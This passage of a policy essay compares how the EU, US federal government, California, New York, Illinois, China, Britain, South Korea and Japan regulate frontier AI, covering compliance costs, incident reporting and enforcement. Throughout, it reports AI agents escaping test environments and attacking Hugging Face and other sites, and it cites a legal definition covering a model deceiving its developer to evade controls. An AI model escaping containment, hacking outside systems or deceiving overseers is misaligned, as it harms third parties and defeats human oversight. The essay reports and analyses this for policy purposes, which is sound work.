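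The first estimates of the AI Act's cost came from *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (Renda, Arroyo and colleagues, 2021), written for the European Commission. The study listed the tasks that each proposed requirement would create, such as keeping records and arranging human oversight, and priced the time they would take. The total was about €29,000 for a high-risk system that cost €170,000 to develop, which DataGuidance's *EU*, a legal news item, reported as 17 percent of the cost of investing in AI. The estimate assumes a company that was doing none of this work already, so the added cost would be lower for a company that was doing some of it.

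Some companies would also need a quality management system, which is a set of written procedures for designing, testing and monitoring their products. The study estimated that setting one up would cost €193,000 to €330,000 and maintaining it would cost about €71,000 a year.

The Center for Data Innovation, an American think tank, turned these figures into a much more alarming total. Mueller also warned in *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years* that a typical small or medium-sized company using a high-risk system would face costs of up to €400,000, which is roughly the highest estimate for setting up a quality management system and running it for a year.

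CEPS (2021), the Brussels institute that led the original study, published a reply after the think tank's figures made headlines. A Commission official told Tech Monitor that the costs were "largely overstated" because the strict duties applied only to high-risk systems. The think tank expected compliance to cost more than €10 billion a year by 2025. If compliance costs 17 percent of investment, that figure implies about €59 billion of investment, all of it in high-risk systems. The Commission expected only 5 to 15 percent of AI applications to be high-risk. If the same share of investment went to those applications, compliance would cost between €0.5 billion and €1.5 billion a year.

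*What costs should we expect from the EU’s AI Act?* examined the costs to individual companies and criticised both the Commission's analysis and the think tank's. Company-level costs are more useful for judging the burden on small firms, because an economy-wide total can look modest even when a few companies pay a great deal.

DIGITALEUROPE, an industry association that wanted the AI Act's deadlines postponed, later estimated the Act's cost at €3.3 billion a year, according to The Parliament Magazine's *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*. That is about half of the think tank's yearly average. The association had no obvious reason to understate the cost, so its figure is some evidence that the think tank's was too high. DIGITALEUROPE puts the cost of complying with cybersecurity regulations at €60.2 billion a year, 18 times its figure for the AI Act.

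All of these estimates are forecasts. The duties on most high-risk systems will not apply until December 2027, so nobody can measure the full cost of complying with them yet. The estimates also leave out the benefits, such as the jobs that qualified applicants would get if a company found and fixed a faulty hiring tool.

Small firms have good reason to worry about fixed costs. If a quality management system costs €250,000, a company with 50 high-risk products pays €5,000 for each, while a start-up with one product pays the full amount. Time is also a problem. *Making digital regulation work*, an article published by the OECD's AI observatory, says that implementing a single technical standard can take 6 to 12 months, and that European standards bodies were considering about 35 for the Act. A large company can work on several at once, but a start-up with one person for the job would need at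 least two years to implement four. The EU has postponed the duties, which gives such a firm more time but does not make the work cheaper.

### Compliance beside the cost of a training run

The American state laws place most of their duties on much larger companies. If a company just above California's \$500 million revenue threshold needed 20 specialists at \$400,000 each to comply, it would spend \$8 million, or about 1.6 percent of its revenue.

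Smaller companies that train a model with more than $10^{26}$ FLOP still have to publish reports on it, but they must already have spent a lot on computing. A chip that performs $4 \times 10^{14}$ useful operations a second performs $1.44 \times 10^{18}$ an hour. If the chip rents for \$2 an hour, a training run of $10^{26}$ FLOP costs about \$139 million, and one at the EU's threshold of $10^{25}$ FLOP costs about \$14 million. A report that cost \$1 million would add 0.7 percent to the cost of the larger run and 7 percent to that of the smaller one. The true percentages would be lower, because developers also pay for salaries, experiments and failed runs.

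Paperwork is a very small expense for the biggest developers. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about \$7 billion on computing in 2024, and compliance costs of \$20 million would have been less than 0.3 percent of that. Delay can cost far more. In the race described earlier, waiting a month while a rival went ahead cost the developer \$300 million, six times the price of the precaution itself. A frontier developer may therefore accept almost any reporting duty but fight hard against a waiting period, particularly one that does not bind its competitors.

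### How costs move from developer to deployer

A developer with a legal duty to prevent harm can pass the cost on to its customers by raising prices. Its contracts also usually leave customers with most of the losses when a model fails.

It still matters whom the law makes responsible, because some work needs doing only once. Suppose 10,000 companies build products on one model, and each needs to know what data the developer trained it on and how often it makes certain errors. If the developer spends \$2 million testing and documenting the model, that comes to \$200 per company. If each company has to spend \$20,000 investigating the model itself, the total is \$200 million, and most of them will learn less because they cannot see the training data.

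Putting this duty on the developer helps small firms in another way. If the developer recovers its \$2 million through slightly higher prices, a start-up that accounts for 0.01% of the model's use pays \$200. The start-up then faces a small charge that grows only as its business does, instead of a fixed cost that might have closed it.

Other work, such as checking a hiring tool for fairness, has to happen where people use the product. A developer could reduce the cost by giving deployers a standard test and instructions for running it, but a hospital and an employer would still need different tests.

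Deployers that adapt a model also risk taking on the developer's duties. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies a general-purpose model normally becomes responsible as its provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. Ordinary fine-tuning needs far less, so most small firms that adapt a model avoid the heaviest duties, though they remain responsible for any high-risk product they build with it.

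### When anyone can download the model

Developers that publish their weights make models cheaper for deployers but have fewer ways to fund safety work, because they may earn nothing from downloads to cover the cost of testing. EU law exempts free and open-source models from some documentation duties, unless they pose systemic risk. This exemption can leave the work to the companies that use the models. *Simplifying European AI Regulation* (2025) reports that companies working with high-risk systems have trouble getting the information they need to comply, particularly when they use open-source models, which EU lawmakers had encouraged.

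A start-up that builds a diagnostic aid on a free model may save \$100,000 in fees and spend most of it finding out how the model works. If 1,000 companies each spent \$20,000 on the same questions, the total would be \$20 million. A government or a group of deployers could commission one thorough test and publish the results for perhaps \$2 million. The saving is largest for models that many companies use, and a hidden fault in those models would also do the most damage.

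Public weights also weaken the precautions of developers that keep theirs private. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports on AISI's first public comparison of open and closed models. Open models such as GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched older closed models at hacking tasks. The best open models were four to seven months behind closed ones, down from six to ten months in 2025. They were also much cheaper to run, and users could easily get around their safeguards because no company controlled access.

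Suppose a safeguard on a closed model prevents \$10 million of damage a month until criminals can do the same thing with an open one. The safeguard prevents \$60 million to \$100 million of damage if the lag is six to ten months, but only \$40 million to \$70 million if it is four to seven months. A safeguard that cost \$50 million would have been worthwhile throughout the earlier range, but not at the lower end of the new one.

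The lag may lengthen again. AISI cautioned that its comparison does not predict whether open models will repeat the more recent jumps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. A few months of protection also help more if defenders use them to repair their systems, which is why Anthropic limited the release of Mythos.

Once an open model has caught up, however, most of the remaining cost of prevention falls on possible victims. A small hospital that has never used AI may need a \$150,000 security upgrade because criminals can now attack it for a few hundred dollars. The developer that published the model has no reason to pay for the upgrade, which may also cost more than the hospital's own expected losses, since patients would suffer much of the harm. If the upgrade saved the hospital \$100,000 a year and its patients another \$200,000, a public grant of a little over \$50,000 would be enough to make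 the hospital buy it.

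## How the European Union, the United States, China and other countries compare

No country has tried any of the four answers in pure form. The European Union comes closest to binding checks on developers, although they can release a model without the EU's approval. The US federal government has mostly waited, while California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that rely largely on disclosure. China revises its rules quickly with its companies' help, but also requires public chatbots to pass an assessment before launch. No government relies mainly on making developers pay for harm. The summer's hacking incidents allow a useful comparison because several governments had to respond to them with very different powers.

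### The European Union's duties and its code

The AI Act's rules on models apply to any developer that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it is based. The developer must document the model, give companies that build on it the information they need, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If the model poses systemic risk, the developer must also test it, assess and reduce the risks, secure it and report serious incidents.

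CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* compares nine sets of rules for frontier models. Using Epoch AI's estimates from May 2026, it counts about 18 models above the EU's threshold for these heavier duties and three above the higher threshold in the American state laws. Outside estimates of training compute can be wrong, as Anthropic's figures showed, but the EU's rules clearly cover more models.

The Act states the heavier duties in only a few broad sentences, and the code of practice supplies the detail. The Commission's first list of signatories in August 2025 had 26 companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code went further than the Act, and no major Chinese developer was on the list. Companies that refuse have the same legal duties but must persuade the Commission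 in some other way that they are meeting them.

The most disputed part of the code was outside evaluation, which the Act does not require. Under the code, a developer must hire external evaluators unless the model is similar to one already considered safe or the developer cannot find anyone qualified. CSIS reports that industry thought the requirement went beyond the Act even with these exceptions, while Yoshua Bengio, who led part of the drafting, argued that companies should not "grade their own homework". The second exception could matter a great deal while qualified evaluators are so scarce. The European Commission has been consulting specialists on what qualifications and independence to require of evaluators.

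The code's deadlines for reporting incidents depend on the kind of harm. A developer has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to people's health, rights or property or to the environment. The deadline is shorter for a breach than for a death, which gives officials a chance to help contain an intrusion that is still under way.

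### What the EU has enforced

Before August 2026, the Commission had to accept whatever access companies offered. IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* reports that OpenAI let officials use a new model in the spring, while the Commission was still waiting for access to Anthropic's Mythos. According to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, Anthropic had offered Mythos to the EU's cybersecurity agency.

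Since 2 August, the Commission's AI Office has been able to demand documents, evaluate models and request access to them, according to The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday*. The maximum fine is 3 percent of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Lawyers disagree about whether the EU can also take a model off the market. Article 93 of the Act lets the Commission request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and a developer that does not comply risks a fine. Barry Scannell, an Irish technology lawyer, told MLex (2026) that the AI Office can do no more than impose fines, which seems too narrow a reading. He argues more convincingly that removing a model from the European market may achieve little if people can still get it on the internet.

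The Commission began by questioning AI companies. On 31 July officials said they were in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Foo's Reuters report, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. By early September the Commission had sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies, according to MLex. The requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026).

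In October, the AI Office sent binding requests to the two companies under inquiry because it judged the documents they had handed over voluntarily insufficient, according to a Euronews report summarised in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). The Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said its first requests concerned security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. The security questions included whether developers run models in environments that the models cannot break out of.

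On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the European Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. These could open in December or be delayed until January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission confirmed only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. So in its first four months of enforcement, the EU has obtained documents that companies had not volunteered, but it has not fined anyone under these rules. Four months is a short time for an investigation of this kind, and opening one would not mean that either company had broken the law.

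### Does the AI Act cover a test?

OpenAI and Anthropic may have a defence, because the Act does not apply to research, testing and development of a model before a company puts it on the market or into service. The incidents happened during tests, and OpenAI never planned to release the model mainly responsible for the attack on Hugging Face.

The Commission could argue, for example, that the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions and that the agents reached real systems. However, the Act defines such testing as a temporary trial outside a laboratory or simulation to gather data, which does not seem to describe an unintended escape. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk, told MLex that the Act should not become a "regulatory black hole" once an experimental agent leaves its controlled environment. That is a sensible aim, but a court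 would still need to find a basis for it in the Act's text.

The Commission has also suggested that a company's internal use of a model might count as placing it on the market. The argument is stronger for a model that employees use every day to write code than for one that the company is only testing. The Commission intends to decide case by case. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, replied that this "is not enough for legal certainty".

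A third argument is based on the duty to assess risks, which covers risks from a model's development. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. This argument is harder to apply to a model that never reached a customer. It may apply more easily to Anthropic, because one of its incidents involved an early version of Opus 4.6, which the company later sold.

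The location of the victims could also matter. The Commission asked both companies whether the breaches had affected organisations in the EU, and MLex reported in September that OpenAI's models had also targeted a German website. A European victim would make it easier to show a risk to the EU, but would not settle whether the exemption applies.

If the companies win this argument, the EU will have detailed rules for models on sale and almost none for a more dangerous model still in testing. Lagodinsky thinks the Act would then need an update. Revising the code would not be enough, because the code cannot narrow an exemption in the Act.

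The Act also regulates how AI is used. Rules requiring certain systems to tell people when they are dealing with AI or seeing AI-generated content took effect in August, and the digital omnibus did not delay them as it did other parts of the law, according to IT Brief UK. The duties on hiring tools and other high-risk systems do not apply yet, so Europe's attempt to regulate AI by its use is still mostly untested.

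### Washington without a statute

The US government has no general law on frontier models, and has spent much of the past year trying to stop the states from regulating them. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws. The order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard", and in July the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, proposed a policy statement under which federal rules could override conflicting state laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports these events and privacy lawyer Alan Butler's objection that neither the president nor the FTC has the authority to override state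 law.

Butler may well be right, but a state can back down before a court rules. Colorado passed a broad law on high-risk AI in 2024. xAI and the Justice Department sued, and in May 2026, before any ruling, the state replaced the law with a lighter one based mainly on notices. The lawsuits were probably not the only reason, because Colorado had already postponed the original law while legislators argued about it.

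Congress could override state laws by statute. In 2025 it considered and dropped a ten-year ban on state AI laws. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan proposed a three-year override, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Their bill, now called the FRONTIER Act, would bar states from imposing new requirements on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, but would still let states regulate people who deploy and use AI.

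In November Trahan proposed turning the bill into a "floor", so that stricter state laws would survive. For example, if the federal deadline for reporting an incident were fifteen days, a state could keep a 72-hour deadline that it might have lost under the earlier text. A floor would let states go on experimenting, but developers would still have to follow several sets of rules. This version will have better prospects in the House when Democrats take control in January, but the president could veto it.

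Federal testing is also voluntary. An executive order in June created a way for companies to give the government access to models before release. CSIS reports that the government's testing centre, CAISI, has agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI. Also in June, the government applied export controls to Anthropic's newest models. The government can therefore ask a developer to have a model tested or, in some cases, block access to it, but it has few clear rules for anything in between.

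### The White House accord

On 29 September, after the hacking incidents, Trump and the leaders of several large technology companies signed a voluntary accord. NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) lists the other signatories as Dario Amodei, Sundar Pichai, Mark Zuckerberg, Greg Brockman, Jensen Huang and Elon Musk. Their companies promised strong internal controls and an independent external auditor to check whether the controls work. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) quotes a further promise to try to keep their AI from accessing "technical systems in unintended ways".

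A committee of each company's own board is to evaluate the auditor's reports. This could improve how companies are run, especially if directors were unaware of the warnings that OpenAI staff had missed. But the steps NPR describes do not include sending the reports to the government, so officials might learn nothing from them.

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and suggested that a committee of about ten people would watch over it. The text raises the possibility of writing the steps into law later, but nothing in it would make a company pay for damage to third parties. Companies were already taking some of these measures or had promised to, so it is hard to tell what the accord has changed. Alex Pascal, who runs a technology research centre at Harvard, objected that the American people suffer the consequences of developers' unsafe decisions, and that only liability, regulation and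 a change in the race between developers would reduce the risk.

### The FTC's subpoenas

The FTC has gone further than the accord. CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (October 2026) that the agency had opened an investigation in the summer into possible violations of consumer protection law and wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Axios reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* that later in October the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives and from people at other AI companies.

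The Federal Trade Commission's (FTC) power to act against unfair or deceptive business practices is the clearest American test of the idea that existing law is enough. If a company falsely told customers that it tested its models in sealed environments, the FTC might call the statement deceptive. It would have a harder case against a company that had promised nothing. The agency usually cannot fine a company for a first deceptive statement, but it can seek an order and then penalties if the company breaks it.

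The FTC's subpoenas may matter more for the information they produce than for any punishment that follows. Representative Casar asked OpenAI for logs of the Hugging Face attack and did not get them, but a company that ignores an FTC subpoena can end up in court. However, what the FTC learns may stay confidential for a long time, and because the agency is looking for violations of consumer law, it may not collect the facts that a safety regulator most needs.

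### California, New York and Illinois

Three US states have laws on frontier models. All three apply the main duties to developers with more than \$500 million in annual revenue that train models above the compute threshold. These developers must publish a safety framework, assess catastrophic risks and report critical incidents.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
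| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if lives are in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Outside audit | Optional | Optional | Every year from 2028 |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes | Not in the final text | Yes |
| Maximum fine | \$1 million per violation | \$1 million, then \$3 million for later violations | \$1 million, then \$3 million for later violations |
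| Who funds the supervision | The state | Large developers, in proportion | Large developers, in proportion |

The details come from Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*, Government Technology and CSIS.

The deadlines apply to very few events. In Illinois, a loss of control or unauthorised access to a model's weights counts as a critical incident only if it kills or injures someone. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than \$1 billion of property. The last category is a model deceiving its developer to evade controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody and did little economic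 damage, so OpenAI might have had nothing to report unless the agents' behaviour met that last test.

Under the EU's code, companies must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days. If that duty applied to the test, European officials would have been entitled to a report that Illinois officials might never get. Broadening the definition would therefore help American regulators more than shortening the deadline.

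New York may be able to fix this without another statute. Its law creates an office in the state's financial regulator that can write rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and MultiState notes that the office may consider more reporting requirements. This is the nearest American equivalent to agile governance, although a company could challenge a new rule in court.

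Illinois has gone furthest on checking what companies report. Its auditors cannot have a financial interest in the developer, and their pay cannot depend on the result. But they mainly check whether the company has followed its own framework, and the state can fine a company that has not. Like liability for broken promises, this may lead developers to promise less. The EU's code partly avoids this problem by specifying what a framework should contain.

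Illinois also requires large developers to send the state quarterly summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risks from models they use internally. The requirement could cover a research model like the one that attacked Hugging Face, if the model was above the compute threshold and the company had assessed it.

The fines are small for companies of this size. Suppose a developer with \$50 billion in revenue can save \$50 million by ignoring a duty. The maximum EU fine would be \$1.5 billion, so the developer would lose money on average if its chance of receiving that fine were above one in thirty. In California, even a certain fine of \$1 million would not deter it. Bad publicity and the risk of a lawsuit might, and the attorney general could count several violations, which would raise the total. Still, the state laws seem to rely more on companies' reputations than on punishment. California's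 law has been in force since January without a publicly known fine, and the other two take effect in 2027.

New York and Illinois make large developers pay for their own supervision. When Governor J.B. Pritzker signed the Illinois law, he described the alternative as letting a few companies "push the costs and detriment onto ordinary people", the Daily Herald reported. But the law does not make developers compensate those people. It gives victims no right to sue over a violation, so they must rely on ordinary tort law.

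The three laws are alike because legislators copied one another and dropped what the industry resisted most. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut down their models, and none of the later laws kept that requirement. New York initially included an audit requirement but later removed it. Gluck (2026), in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*, describes the final amendments as a move towards California's text. Phillips-Robins and Singer (2026), in *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California on Frontier AI*, consider this convergence more important than the remaining differences. Convergence makes compliance cheaper, but it also means that the states are testing nearly the same rules.

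### China

China has the most extensive checks before launch. If a generative AI service offered to the Chinese public could influence public opinion, the company must pass a security assessment and register the service with the internet regulator, the CAC. Officials have interpreted this condition broadly. A business that builds on an already registered model through its programming interface can use a simpler procedure, so a small firm does not have to repeat all the developer's work. By the end of March 2025, 346 services had completed the full registration.

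A national standard, GB/T 45654, explains how to do the assessment. The company needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions on 31 listed risks, including banned political content, discrimination and violations of privacy. At least 90 percent of the sampled answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 percent of a set of questions that it should not answer, and no more than 5 percent of a set that it should answer. The last requirement is sensible, because a company could otherwise pass by making its chatbot refuse almost everything.

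However, an average can hide a serious weakness. If the company spread its questions evenly over the 31 risks, a model could fail every question on three of them and still give acceptable answers to about 90.3 percent. The test also focuses on what a chatbot writes, so it would reveal little about whether an agent could break into a company's network. For that reason, although it is a binding check before release, it is not the kind that Amodei or Lifland has in mind.

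The Interim Measures cover only services offered to the public, so an unreleased research model could fall outside China's registration system, as it might fall outside the EU's AI Act. General laws against hacking would still apply. The two systems differ in almost every other way, but they share this gap because both grew out of rules for products.

China's labelling rules took effect in September 2025. Companies must visibly label much AI-generated text, sound and video, and embed hidden information in the file to identify the content's source. Platforms must check uploads for this information and mark content as confirmed, possible or suspected AI output. This divides the work of detecting fakes between developers and platforms, but someone who generates an image on a private computer can leave the labels out.

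Chinese regulators have used their powers on a large scale, mostly against small products and banned content. In June 2025 the CAC reported that the first stage of a campaign against AI misuse had dealt with more than 3,500 AI products and removed over 960,000 pieces of content. The campaign shows that officials can act quickly against many services, but the figures do not indicate whether any of those services was dangerous in the way frontier models may be.

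Changes to the Cybersecurity Law matter for AI companies because the Interim Measures rely on other laws for fines. Amendments in force since January 2026 raised the highest fine for security failures to 10 million yuan, about \$1.4 million, when the consequences are particularly serious. They also added an article that provides for support for AI research and stronger monitoring of AI risks. The article sets general policy but no detailed duties for developers, so agencies are free to write and revise the specific rules.

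In October 2026 China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some for models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne (October 2026), in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*, reports that companies would need permission to deploy restricted models abroad, but not to let foreigners use them through a website, an app or a programming interface. Technology already public through open-source releases or papers would be exempt. According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (October 2026), companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance until a final list takes effect.

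The ministry says one of its aims is to prevent misuse. That aim alone would not easily explain why published models are exempt, since they are the hardest to control. The controls fit better with China's rivalry with the United States. The two countries did agree in September to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents, but NPR reports that Trump said soon afterwards he did not want to cooperate too much with China.

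### Britain, South Korea and Japan

Britain has the most practical experience of testing models, but no statute obliges developers to cooperate. AISI depends on agreements with companies, which have let it test some of the most capable models before release. These agreements have worked well enough to produce the Zero Energy results, and AISI can design a new test without waiting for Parliament. But a company that refused to take part would not face a fine, and AISI cannot block a release. Anthropic's refusal to give a parliamentary committee the full METR report shows how much still depends on a company's consent. Prime Minister Andy Burnham has called for a global pact to keep humans in control of AI, which Demis Hassabis endorsed, according to VandeHei and Allen. Taxpayers fund AISI and so pay for part of the testing that developers would otherwise have to commission.

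South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, covers models and uses. Developers of models trained with at least $10^{26}$ FLOP must assess and reduce risks throughout the model's life and report the results to the science ministry. Companies must tell users when they are dealing with generative AI, and those that offer AI for "high-impact" purposes such as healthcare have further duties. Much of the detail is in a decree, which ministers can change more easily than the Act. The ministry can investigate a company and order it to correct a violation. The maximum fine is only 30 million won, roughly \$20,000, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least a year. This grace period gives companies time to learn the rules, but it also leaves unclear how firmly the ministry will enforce them.

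Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025 has no fines. It asks companies to cooperate with government policy and lets officials study cases in which AI has violated people's rights and advise companies. When users of xAI's Grok were making sexualised images of real people in January 2026, the Cabinet Office asked X to improve its safeguards. Officials can make such requests quickly and revise their guidelines without a new law. Older laws on privacy, copyright and crime still apply. Japan's approach is close to the agile governance that Xue recommends, but lacks the threat of suspension that makes Chinese companies respond. It may work for companies that care about their standing in Japan, but it gives the state little leverage over foreign developers that don't.

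### What the comparison can show

The table sets the jurisdictions against the three problems.

| Jurisdiction | How officials update the rules | What the state learns | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | The Commission can revise the code and the threshold; changing the Act takes years | Documents, incident reports and access to models on demand, but perhaps not for research models | Developers pay for compliance and taxpayers for the AI Office |
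| US government | Mostly by executive order | What companies volunteer, and what the FTC can subpoena | Companies pay for voluntary measures; victims bear much of the remaining harm |
| California, New York and Illinois | New statutes; New York's office can also write rules | Frameworks, risk summaries and a narrow set of incidents; audits in Illinois from 2028 | Large developers, which also fund supervision in New York and Illinois |
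| China | Agencies issue and revise measures within months | Test results and documents for public services, and technical data during inspections | Developers, deployers and platforms |
| United Kingdom | AISI changes its tests by agreement with developers | Results of its own tests, when companies cooperate | Mostly taxpayers |
| South Korea | Ministers amend a decree under a framework law | Risk reports on the largest models, and answers to investigators | Developers and deployers, with very small fines |
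| Japan | The government revises plans and guidelines | What companies share when officials ask | Companies that choose to act, and taxpayers |

This comparison is most useful for showing what is feasible, and it does not show that any particular system prevents harm. China has registered hundreds of services before launch and still has a large AI industry, so compulsory assessment need not stop companies from releasing products. Britain shows that a government can run serious tests, and the Commission's October requests suggest that regulators can use legal powers to get information that companies do not provide voluntarily.

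One reason is that the rules are so new. Suppose that four serious escapes from testing would happen each year without any new rules, and that a good law would halve this number. If escapes are independent and happen at a steady rate, the chance of seeing none in four months is

$$e^{-4/3} \approx 0.26$$

without the law and

$$e^{-2/3} \approx 0.51$$

with it. A quiet autumn would be only about twice as likely under the good law, so it would be weak evidence that the law worked. For a catastrophe that might happen once in fifty years, a few years without one would tell us almost nothing.

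Differences between countries' industries make the comparison harder. A document from the Council of the EU acknowledges that companies mainly develop frontier capabilities outside the Union. The EU is therefore regulating mostly foreign companies, which it can fine or exclude from its market, while the US government also has to consider jobs and investment at home. If Japan has fewer incidents than the United States, this is most likely because fewer frontier developers test their models there. Governments also choose rules partly to suit their industries. A country that hopes to catch up may prefer light rules, so the state of its industry could explain both its rules and how fast the industry grows afterwards.

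Politics also affects how each government can use its powers. Even if China enforced a rule quickly, an American agency with the same rule might not be able to, because courts and elections constrain American agencies far more.

The jurisdictions also influence one another. A safety framework that a company publishes for California can be read in Tokyo, and a fault that British testers find may lead the developer to fix the model for everyone. Japan can therefore benefit from stricter rules elsewhere without adopting them itself. CSIS adds that the European and American rules developed together and involved many of the same companies, experts and campaign groups. Bengio supported California's SB 1047 and then worked on the EU's code, and Rishi Bommasani worked on both the code and California's report on frontier AI. That so many governments chose safety frameworks is therefore weaker evidence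 that the frameworks are a good idea than if each government had reached the idea separately.

Following the same companies before and after a rule changes would be more informative than comparing countries. A good opportunity will come in 2028, when Illinois starts requiring audits of developers that will already have reported on themselves for years under California's law. If the auditors find serious problems that those reports left out, other states will have a much better reason to require audits too.
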